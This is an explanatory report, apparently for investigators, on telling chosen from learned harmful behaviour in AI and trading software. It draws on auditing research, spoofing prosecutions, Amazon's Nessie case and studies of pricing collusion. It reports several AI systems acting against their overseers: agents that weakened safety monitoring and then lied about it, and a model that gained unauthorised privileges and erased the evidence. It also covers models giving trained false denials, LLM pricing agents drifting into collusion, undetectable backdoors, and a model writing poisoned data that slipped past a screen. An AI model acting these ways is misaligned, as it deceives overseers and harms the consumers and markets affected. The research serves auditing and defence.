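*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved form of honesty steering found 83 to 91 percent of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench's document-trained models, compared with 35 to 39 percent for the original steering and 42 to 44 percent for chat alone. The improvement came from new contrasting examples for defining honesty and a better way of applying the steering. So the poor result in the original test was largely due to the version of steering used, though the new version was tested only on the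 models that are easier to investigate.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use training itself as a test. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small share of its adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should need less change to display it openly. They measure this with a ratio:

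recovered behaviour = score when a few weights can change ÷ score when all of them can

One test of the method used an open Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5 percent of the weights free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search had found neither of those two behaviours in the model. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from. It works only when the share of weights free to change is within a certain range, because a model learns nothing if too few can change and learns any behaviour if all of them can.

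This method requires examples of a behaviour, so an investigator must already suspect the behaviour to use it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. A high ratio suggests that the model already tended to behave this way, but not that anyone wanted it to. For example, nobody is known to have deliberately introduced the Qwen model's false claims about running code.

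Results on planted behaviours depend on how researchers planted them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Tools that examine a model's internals still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had blended it into the developer's ordinary training, and much harder when the model had learned it by imitating another model.

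This is a problem for investigators because developers routinely blend and imitate. Someone who wanted to hide a behaviour could do the same, and the model would look like the product of normal practice.

### Asking why a model did something

An investigator often knows what a model did and wants to know why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, try to answer this by translating the model's activations into English with a *natural language autoencoder*, which consists of two modified copies of the model. One writes a short description of the activations, and the other reconstructs them from that description alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate, on the theory that a description that allows this must contain much of the same information as the activations.

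The method has helped find at least one human mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The method's translations suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. An investigator looking for design intent would learn from this that people had caused the behaviour, probably by accident.

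The descriptions can also be wrong. They sometimes mention details not in the text, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only a dynasty. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that nothing in the training makes a description rule out other explanations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more worrying experiment, in which researchers began the training with implausible descriptions. The resulting translator rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. Accurate rebuilding therefore does not prove that a description is true.

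Developers already use the translations produced by natural language autoencoders to judge what a model was aiming at. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that gained unauthorised privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The translations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. That may be right, but an investigator could have inferred the same thing from the deletion alone.

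Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether translations could reveal the cause of an error. They gave a model 31 multiple-choice questions, marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If the model got that last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether it had caused the error. A judge then had to determine this from the translation alone. Their improved translator did better than the original on most other tests, but not on this one.

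In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma read a function that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 but gave a different range in 26 of 30 answers, typically 2 to 9. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range but did not set one. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30 answers.

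AI agents tried to predict the results of many such experiments. Some saw only the conversation, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the three tools improved the predictions. The natural language autoencoder's output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but it identified one as causing the other in only 0.6 percent of the cases where this was true.

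Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because they leave something foreign in the activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. A natural error usually comes from something visible in the input. For such errors, changing the input and rerunning the model is still the better test when an investigator can do it, and it costs a dollar or two per investigation.

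### Whether neurons are easier to read than researchers thought

Some of the difficulty may come from the tools, because researchers have often assumed that a model's neurons, the individual units in its layers, can't be interpreted. In the standard example, a neuron in an old image-recognition model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron to save space, and they built sparse autoencoders to separate them.

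In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misreading. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the essay explains the famous neuron as a detector of a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata offers the general claim as a working hypothesis and estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function if positive and negative responses are counted separately.

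Two other papers support parts of this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion, describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, and that comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with the original's helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained for the purpose.

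One reason for doubt is that Goodfire's figures on sparsity come from a single model, as *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) notes. Keeping only the strongest 7.8 percent of certain neurons for each token made that model's predictions just 2.9 percent worse. inneratom-ai applied the same limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many per token as the smallest, so an expert would have more to explain. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' private models. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment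 Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings.

If Cammarata is right, an expert in court could point to a part of the actual model instead of a second model that only approximates it, which would give the other side less to attack. But a neuron in the pharmacy's model that responded only to housebound customers would be no better evidence of what the staff wanted than a sparse autoencoder feature that did the same.

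### Behaviours that somebody has hidden well

A developer could in theory defeat all these methods with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, given certain assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect with any feasible amount of computing.

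"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first shows that a backdoor can be hidden from investigators who can only submit inputs. For example, a bank's loan program could approve any application whose smallest details, such as the last few digits of each figure, contain a valid digital signature. Only someone with the secret key can produce one. Anyone else could submit applications for years without finding a case in which the program differs from one without the backdoor. Such a backdoor can be added to any classifier, provided that digital signatures are secure, but an expert with access to the weights might notice the part that checks for a signature.

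Their other result shows that a dishonest developer can tamper with a model in a way that even an expert who has the weights and the training data cannot detect. The developer trains the model in the normal way but tampers with the random numbers that determine part of the network. The proof covers only certain simple kinds of network, not modern language models, and assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. It also suggests that this particular attack can be prevented by having somebody else choose the random numbers and requiring the developer to prove that it used them.

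A later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), showed that for some kinds of task a backdoor can be removed without first being detected. This protects the model's users but does not help an investigator establish whether there was a backdoor. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the stronger result to more networks. Its method relies on more demanding cryptography and requires scrambling the model first, which would itself give an investigator reason to question the model.

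For a backdoor of this kind, every feasible test of the model would have a likelihood ratio of about 1. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a log containing a triggered application or a secret key on somebody's laptop. If an investigator found a working key, the likelihood ratio would be very large, because a signature check would not end up in a loan model by accident.

Hiding a behaviour in training data does not require such mathematics. Developers screen their data for harmful material, and *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable one such screen was by telling a Claude model to write data that would pass it but make a small research model misbehave. Claude could practise against the screen without limit, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by putting the behaviour in fiction and role-play.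 The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker, and the screen resembled only one of several defences that Anthropic uses.

A clean screening report shows that a developer checked its data, but not that the data was harmless. It also proves little about intent, since a careful saboteur and an honest developer could both produce one. Logs from the screening system might be more useful, because they could show that someone submitted hundreds of slightly different versions of the same story until one passed, which would be grounds for suspicion.

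### A model's own account

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and most will produce an explanation afterwards if asked. Either account is evidence of why the model gave its answer only if it reflects the process that produced that answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested written reasoning by adding hints to questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent. Both models are now old, but Karvonen and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning in 2026, in experiments without planted hints.

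A model's explanations of its behaviour after the fact can also be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to a question would have changed their answers. The models improved a great deal, but only to about the level of a stronger model that had read the same conversation. In a separate test, two models each learned to predict their own behaviour and the other's, and neither had an advantage in predicting its own. The researchers found no sign that a model has special access to its own workings. When they trained models to give full explanations instead, the results were mixed, and some explanations were confident, specific and wrong.

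A model's account of itself is more like the opinion of an outside expert than the testimony of a witness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such accounts still help people predict what a model will do. An investigator can treat one as a hypothesis and test it, for example by removing the supposed cause and running the model again.

Investigators should be especially cautious about a model's denials, because AuditBench showed how easily training can produce them. Before the training against confession, the document-trained models failed to confess on about 49 percent of prompts. If a model without the behaviour always denies having it, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.49 ÷ 1, which is modest evidence that the behaviour is absent. After KTO training against confession, the models failed to confess on about 98 percent of prompts, so the ratio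 rises to 0.98 and a denial is almost no evidence. Investigators should ask whether anyone trained the model to deny things, since the records of that training may reveal more about what the developer knew than any answer from the model.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent in their tasks, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

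If an employee had disabled an alarm and lied about it, a court might infer a guilty mind. The same inference from the agent's denial would be much weaker, because training can produce false denials for many reasons, and the inference would not extend to anyone at OpenAI. Investigators should be equally careful with a confession that blames the developer. If the pharmacy's model wrote that the staff had told it to charge housebound customers more, an investigator should look for that order in the model's instructions and training data before believing the claim.

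## Reading instructions, documents and testimony

If the pharmacy's staff ordered higher prices for housebound customers, somebody probably typed, approved or heard the order. In the best-known American conviction for spoofing, the programmer told a jury what his client had asked for.

### United States v. Coscia

Michael Coscia traded commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell goods such as copper at a set price on a later date. He commissioned two trading programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from a programmer named Jeremiah Park. In about ten weeks from August 2011 they earned him $1.4 million. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the opinion of the federal appeals court in Chicago, describes one trade in copper:

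1. The program offered to sell five contracts at 32,755, slightly above the market price.
2. It placed large orders to buy at 32,740, then 32,745, then 32,750. Other traders saw what looked like rising demand, and somebody bought the five contracts at 32,755.
3. It offered to buy five contracts at 32,750 and placed large orders to sell, for 184 contracts in all, at 32,770 and then 32,765. Copper now seemed plentiful, the price fell, and somebody sold it five contracts at 32,750.
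4. It cancelled the large orders at once.

All this took about two-thirds of a second. The programs repeated it tens of thousands of times and placed more than 450,000 large orders.

The large orders put up to $50 million at risk, so Coscia needed nobody to accept them. Park testified that the programs cancelled a large order under any of three conditions:

- a set time had passed, usually a few milliseconds
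- another trader had filled part of the large order
- other traders had completely filled the small order

Many legitimate orders have a time limit, so one is not suspicious by itself. Cancelling on a partial fill is much stranger, because a trader who wants to sell 50 contracts and has sold three normally still wants to sell the other 47. A cautious dealer might withdraw the rest for fear that the buyer knew something the dealer didn't, but that would not explain why the small orders had no such rule. The link to the small order is the most revealing condition, because it suggests that the large order had no use once the small one had traded.

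The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, had asked Coscia about the difference before the trial. He answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that it was less risky that way and that he had thought it was common sense.

Prosecutors also had his trading history:

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
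| Large orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |
| Average order size ÷ average size filled | About 16 | 0.9 to 2.6 for other traders |

The jury convicted him on all counts, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

### What the code, the figures and the programmer each proved

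The cancelling conditions proved that somebody had built the programs to avoid trading the large orders. The jury heard about the conditions from Park, but an expert could have found them in the source code. The code would not have proved who had asked for them, and if nobody could say, "that's just how it was programmed" might have worked as a defence.

The jury learned from the figures that the programs behaved in real markets as Park had described. Coscia's lawyers replied that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders. That is a fair point about any single order, since about 35 percent of other traders' large orders also disappeared within a second, and one such disappearance therefore has a likelihood ratio below 3. The gap between the cancellation rates of Coscia's large and small orders is much harder to explain, because a general habit of cancelling would affect both.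 A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that Coscia was the only trader examined from that period with such a gap.

Park testified that Coscia wanted the programs to act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were "used to pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted a reaction from other traders' algorithms. An investigator should separate what Coscia said, which Park could report as fact, from what Coscia meant, on which Park could only give an opinion. Park also had a reason to attribute the idea to his client, because he had written the programs himself. His account was credible largely because the conditions and the figures both fitted it.

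It is unclear whether the case would have stood without Park's testimony. The Seventh Circuit wrote that "no single piece of evidence necessarily establishes spoofing" and relied on all the evidence together. Law360 (2017) reported that at the hearing Judge Ripple, who later wrote the opinion, pointed to Park's testimony as critical. The law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel doubted that the decision would support a conviction based on statistics alone. Another federal court had already rejected the argument that traders who cancel some of their orders must never have meant to fill them.

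Besides statistics, prosecutors would still have had the source code and Coscia's interview with the CFTC. In it he said he had noticed that more trading took place when one side of the market was larger than the other, and had made a program to create lopsided markets. With that evidence, the conviction would probably have survived an appeal, where the court asks only whether a rational jury could have reached the verdict. Persuading the jury would have been harder, because without the word "decoy" the jurors would have had to work out the program's purpose from the timing of cancelled orders.

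### United States v. Thakkar

In 2018 the Justice Department charged Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer who ran a small Illinois firm called Edge Financial Technologies. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had ordered a custom program from the firm in 2011 for about $24,000. Sarao had pleaded guilty to spoofing that allegedly contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes. According to Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019), only traders had faced such charges before Thakkar.

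Sarao wanted his large orders to be visible but last in line. The exchange filled orders at the same price in the order they arrived, and a trader who increased the size of an order lost their place in the queue. Edge's "back-of-book" function used this rule. If Sarao offered 500 contracts and other traders then offered 200 at the same price, the function reduced his order to 499 and raised it to 500 again, which put it behind theirs. If anybody still filled part of it, the function cancelled the rest, as Coscia's programs did.

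Sarao, testifying for the prosecution, told the jury that the contract Thakkar drafted recorded his wish not to be "hit" on certain orders, meaning that he didn't want them filled. He was confident that Thakkar knew enough about trading to realise what the program was for. But he conceded that the two had never agreed to spoof the market, that he didn't think they were colluding, and that he alone decided when to place and cancel orders.

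The Justice Department's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar* lists one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy on 4 April 2019 and later declared a mistrial on the spoofing counts, according to the court entries in FinanceFeeds' *Jury fails to reach unanimous verdict in spoofing case targeting software developer* (2019). *DOJ Abandons “Secondary” Spoofing Case* (Eby, 2019) attributes the acquittal to a lack of evidence of any agreement between Thakkar and Sarao. Ten of the twelve jurors favoured Thakkar on the spoofing counts. The judge then dismissed the indictment at the government's request, so no jury ever decided whether Thakkar knew what Sarao was planning.

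The evidence of what the software did was about as good as in Coscia's case. But a request to stay at the back of the queue describes a function without giving a reason for it. Thakkar's defence was that he was not a trader and had only passed Sarao's specification to his employees, who built what it described. Prosecutors said they had not charged Park because he didn't know Coscia intended anything wrong. That is a little odd, since the word "decoy" reveals more about purpose than anything Sarao reportedly told Thakkar.

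The CFTC had also sued Thakkar and his firm, Edge. Rosen (2020) reports that the parties agreed to drop the claims against Thakkar permanently, while Edge accepted a court order and paid $72,600. The *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2020) finds that Edge knew its client planned to spoof, citing emails, telephone calls and online meetings. In one meeting, Edge's employees watched the client place simulated orders and heard him explain how the program should place and cancel them. The order also quotes the written statement of work: "he doesn't want to be hit on the join orders".

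The finding carries limited weight because Edge neither admitted nor denied it, and no judge or jury tested the evidence at a trial. It also concerns only what the firm knew and doesn't identify any employee who knew it. The order is more useful as a guide to what investigators should request, especially recordings and notes of demonstrations, because a client who shows how a program should work often explains why it should work that way.

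Engineers can still face such claims. Bennett (2026) describes an April 2026 order that resolved the CFTC's claims of fraud and aiding and abetting against Nishad Singh, the former head of engineering at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was not a trader either. The CFTC did not seek a penalty because he had cooperated.

### Which records show purpose

Most software teams leave several kinds of record that an investigator can compare:

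| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Specification or contract | What the customer asked for | Often describes a function without the reason |
| Ticket (an entry in a team's list of requests and faults) | Who wanted a change, and when | Usually brief, with the reason left to conversation |
| Version history | Who changed each line, and what it replaced | That person may have been following orders |
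| Choice of objective | What the team wanted training to increase, and what it gave up | Seldom mentions side effects |
| System prompt (a language model's standing instructions) | What the firm told the model to do, in ordinary words | Somebody may have copied it, and the model may not have obeyed it |
| Test results | What the team could have known before launch | The person in charge may not have read them |
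| Warnings and replies | Who knew of a risk and what they decided | Silence can mean consent or an unread message |

These records are most useful when the investigator puts them in date order. Suppose a tester at the pharmacy reports on Monday that housebound customers pay 40 percent more. On Tuesday a manager replies, "Noted, keep going", and on Wednesday somebody closes the tester's ticket as "working as intended". Each message proves little alone, but together they are strong evidence that the manager knew about the overcharge and accepted it. If the ticket had been closed before the report arrived, "working as intended" would probably refer to something else.

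System prompts are worth particular attention because people write them in plain language. A line such as "customers who rely on delivery rarely object to higher prices" would show that somebody had thought about exploiting those customers. A deleted instruction can be as revealing as a deleted test. If someone removed an instruction never to charge housebound customers more from an early prompt, whoever wrote that instruction had foreseen the problem.

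### Why the choice of objective matters

Everyone at the pharmacy can admit that the program's objective was profit without admitting much. An investigator can learn more from the objectives the team considered and rejected. Suppose an engineer proposed subtracting a penalty for charging more than the list price:

objective = expected profit − k × (price − list price)

The number *k* sets the size of the penalty. As before, a housebound customer brings an expected profit of $4.75 at the $25 list price and $13.50 at $35. With the penalty, the higher price scores 13.50 − 10*k*. The program prefers $35 only if

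13.50 − 10k > 4.75

so only if *k* is less than 0.875. With *k* at 1 the housebound customer pays $25, and with *k* at 0.5 she pays $35. A customer with other pharmacies nearby already pays $25 without any penalty, so *k* makes no difference to her.

If somebody lowered *k* from 1 to 0.5, the change would therefore raise prices only for people who could not shop elsewhere. Whether the change proves purpose depends on what whoever made it had seen. A manager who chose 0.5 after seeing a table of prices for each group of customers probably wanted the result or at least accepted it, but one who saw only a forecast of total profit might not have known whose prices would rise. So the investigator should ask for the charts and tables that people saw when they chose the number, as well as the number itself.

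### Amazon's Project Nessie

A current American case depends partly on what a pricing program was for. In September 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon over its pricing and treatment of sellers. Marianas Variety's *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon* quotes the FTC's description of a secret algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, that identified products where Amazon predicted other online shops would follow its price increases. The FTC says the algorithm cost American households more than $1 billion.

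Suppose Amazon and a rival both sell a kettle for $20, and the rival's software copies Amazon's prices. Amazon raises its price to $22, the rival follows, and shoppers can no longer find the kettle for $20. Any shop may raise a price and hope that others do the same, so these price rises alone would not show whether Amazon had built a program to cause them.

The FTC therefore relies on internal records. Its complaint alleges that Amazon paused Nessie during Prime Day sales and the holiday season, when it expected more attention from the press and customers, and turned it back on afterwards. It also alleges that in 2022 a senior executive asked about using "our old friend Nessie" again to increase profits. The pauses may mean that people at Amazon expected an outcry, although a retailer might also avoid experimenting with prices in its busiest weeks. The executive's question is better evidence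 because it shows someone who could order the program's use connecting it with higher profits. Cord Cutters News reports that the FTC also called Nessie "a covert operation", but an accuser's description proves nothing about Amazon's purpose.

Amazon says the program had almost the opposite purpose. A spokesman said in 2023 that the FTC had grossly mischaracterised Nessie, and that it was meant to stop automatic price matching from driving some prices unsustainably low. He said Amazon ran it on some products for a few years, but it did not work as intended and the company scrapped it. In court, Amazon argued more generally that the FTC had confused "common retail practices" with anticompetitive conduct.

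How the team measured success could help decide between these accounts. Reports on how often rivals followed a price increase and how much profit resulted would support the FTC's account, while reports on how many products had been selling at a loss would support Amazon's.

Law360 reports that in February 2026 the FTC asked the judge to assume that Amazon had used self-deleting messages on the app Signal to hide the anticompetitive nature of its rules on sellers' prices. Amazon called the accusation "reckless". The allegation concerns those rules, so even if it is true, it may provide little evidence about Nessie.

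The judge has permanently dismissed New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's state-law claims over the price-raising project, according to a Law360 report of March 2025. The FTC's case is due to go to trial in Seattle on 29 March 2027, before a judge without a jury. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that both sides answered each other's main pretrial requests on 25 November 2026, with replies due on 23 December. The trial date may move. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether the trial should start in March.

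### How a purpose gets lost

Coscia told Park directly what he wanted, whereas Sarao told Thakkar, who passed the specification to his employees. People who pass on a request usually say what the code should do and leave out why, since a programmer can do the work without knowing the reason. At the pharmacy, a manager might ask for "better margins from people who don't switch". A product planner turns this into a ticket to "add a mobility factor", and a vendor's programmer writes a line that multiplies two numbers. The programmer could honestly testify that the line had no particular purpose.

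An investigator should trace such a request back towards the person who first made it, asking everyone who passed it on what they heard, from whom and in what words. It is best to interview them separately, before they compare memories. People can divide the work deliberately to hide its purpose, but software is so often built this way that the division is almost no evidence of a plot. An instruction not to tell the vendor what a setting is for would be much more suspicious.

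Time makes all this harder. Park testified about four years after Coscia had used his programs, and Thakkar's trial began about eight years after Sarao placed his order. By March 2027, Nessie will have been out of use for several years if Amazon's account is right. Employees leave, and the company may not keep their accounts and laptops. A court can summon a former employee, who may speak more freely than a current one but may also have a grudge. People also tend to adjust their memories to fit what they learned later. An engineer who has read about the overcharge in a newspaper may sincerely remember worrying about it. If a message from the time contradicts the memory, the message is normally the better evidence.

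### Code written by AI tools

When an AI coding tool writes the code, there may be no programmer to explain it. Suppose the pharmacy's manager types, "Raise margins on repeat orders where customers are unlikely to switch", and the tool writes the line that charges housebound customers 40 percent more. The tool could do this without anyone at the pharmacy having thought about housebound people. The same line written by hand would be almost conclusive evidence that someone meant to target them. With the tool, an accident is more plausible. If the probability of an accident rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the likelihood ratio falls from 900 to 90. The line is still strong evidence, but the prompt is now the best record of what anyone wanted.

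An investigator who has the prompt can run it again. If the same version of the tool writes a similar line in 40 of 100 attempts, the manager's general request is enough to explain it. If the line never appears, somebody may have asked for it in another message. The test has to include whatever else the tool read, such as the existing code and the company's customer records, because a field called "housebound" in the database might have led the tool to write the line. The investigator should also ask who reviewed the line before release, since a person who read and approved it knew what it did even if a machine wrote it.

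The other documents also need more care, because a coding tool can write specifications, tickets, tests and the notes that explain each change. A note that reads "captures higher willingness to pay among low-mobility customers" may be a programmer's admission or a tool's description of its own code. Version histories often name the person who submitted a change, not the tool that wrote it, so an investigator cannot assume the named person chose the words.

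Courts can order parties to preserve and hand over conversations with AI systems. In the copyright litigation that *The New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. That duty largely ended in September. In November the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a more senior judge upheld the order in January 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled in February 2026 that legal privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude from prosecutors, even though he had shared them with his lawyers.

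Neither case concerned prompts for writing code, but there is no obvious reason to treat those prompts differently from a manager's emails to a programmer. The prompts may no longer exist, however. In 2025, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code by default deleted the transcripts on a programmer's computer after 30 days. An investigator who arrived at the pharmacy in June could not recover a prompt from January unless the firm had changed that setting or the provider had kept its own copy. Some teams save prompts alongside the resulting code, which takes very little storage. Those saved prompts may also be the only way for a firm to prove later that it had asked for something harmless.

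## Telling chosen behaviour from learned behaviour

If a program was told only to increase profit and found a harmful way to do it, the saved prompt does little to show whether anyone chose that method. The prompt doesn't mention the method, but somebody may have wanted it, noticed it or had every chance to notice it. Pricing programs are the best-studied example. Economists have shown in simulated markets that two of them can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

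### Four verdicts

Suppose the pharmacy and its only local rival each let a learning program set the price of vitamins, and both prices settle well above the competitive level. An investigator could reach one of four verdicts about the pharmacy:

- *Chosen*: somebody wanted the programs to stop competing, and picked or kept the design for that reason.
- *Foreseen and accepted*: nobody was aiming at this, but somebody who could have stopped it knew that it was happening or likely to happen, and let it continue.
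- *Foreseeable but missed*: nobody knew, but reasonable care would have revealed it.
- *Unforeseeable*: reasonable care would not have revealed it.

These correspond roughly to purpose, knowledge or recklessness, negligence, and no fault.

A manager who wants high prices and one who only tolerates them may read the same reports and approve the same launch. To tell them apart, an investigator should look for decisions that make sense only if somebody wanted the rival to stop competing. For example, a manager might order the program to answer every price cut by the rival with a deeper one, "until they learn". A manager who only tolerated the high prices would have no reason to give that order.

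To show that somebody accepted the behaviour, the investigator has to prove that a particular person knew about it. A chart of rising profits is weak proof, since the person reading it may have thought more people were buying vitamins. A message saying that the rival "always follows us up now" is much stronger proof.

If nobody at the firm knew, the remaining question is what reasonable care would have revealed. An outsider can help answer it without the firm's emails by finding out what researchers had published by the launch date and what a sensible test would have shown.

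What people learn after the launch also counts, as in the Quoine case. If someone works out what the program is doing and leaves it running, the verdict on its behaviour from then on is at least *foreseen and accepted*.

### How two programs learn not to undercut each other

Suppose a bottle of vitamins costs each pharmacy $10, and each can charge $15 or $20. The table gives the pharmacy's daily profit.

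| | Rival charges $15 | Rival charges $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy charges $15 | $100 | $170 |
| Pharmacy charges $20 | $50 | $150 |

The pharmacy earns more that day by charging $15, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so two sellers who think only about today both charge $15 and earn $100. Sellers who compete every day can do better if each expects the other to retaliate, because undercutting would then earn an extra $20 today but lose $50 on every later day that both charge $15.

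Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that programs can learn this by trial and error. They used a method called Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each estimate is the long-run profit from charging a certain price, given what both sellers charged last time. After each period the program updates one of them:

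new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much it values later profit. In their main experiment α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. With that δ, charging $20 forever alongside the rival is worth 150 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or $3,000. Suppose the pharmacy's program estimates that undercutting is also worth $3,000, and tries it. It earns $170, but the rival responds by cutting its own price, and the best estimate in that situation is only $2,700. The new estimate for undercutting is

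0.85 × 3,000 + 0.15 × (170 + 0.95 × 2,700) ≈ $2,960

Undercutting now looks worse than leaving the price alone, though nobody told the program anything about retaliation.

Economists measure how far such programs have moved from competition towards monopoly with this formula:

profit measure = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the sellers earn as much as if one company owned both. If the two pharmacies average $140 a day each, the measure is (140 − 100) ÷ (150 − 100) = 0.8. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the measure averaged between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the learning settings.

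The programs' high profits could have come from learning badly rather than from learning to retaliate, so the researchers tested for retaliation by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to the old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut lost money overall for the program that made it. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, or set them to give much less weight to future profits, profits fell close to the competitive level.

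The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. Calvano and colleagues admit that this could mean several years, even if a period lasted only a few minutes. The cooperation also depended on the partner. When the researchers matched trained programs with new opponents, the profit measure fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then mostly recovered.

### Language models and small changes in the prompt

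Language models do not need this training, because they can already follow an instruction about prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 compete for 300 periods. Each copy received the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. They instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit, and did not suggest cooperating with the competitor or retaliating against it.

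The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. One added that the model "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other added a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. Average profit with the reminder was 28.6, between the competitive profit of 22.3 and the monopoly profit of 33.75, which put the profit measure at about 0.55. Without the reminder, profits were close to the monopoly level. The reminder gave the model no new information, because GPT-4 answered yes every time under either prompt when the researchers asked whether lower prices usually sell more.

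Judging by the models' notes, one reason for the high prices may have been to avoid price wars. To test this, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the model choose again. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, and fell by about as much when the replacement sentences were about undercutting. This is better evidence than a model's explanation alone, although the researchers also erased some other notes, which may have contributed to the effect.

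A prompt meant to encourage competition may fail to do so. In theory, sellers who care less about the future should compete harder, so the researchers told the models to prefer profit received sooner. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the models wrote about price wars more often.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the prompt that had produced the highest prices. Average profit was 27.19, so the profit measure was (27.19 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29), or about 0.43. The newer model's profit was less extreme but still well above the competitive level.

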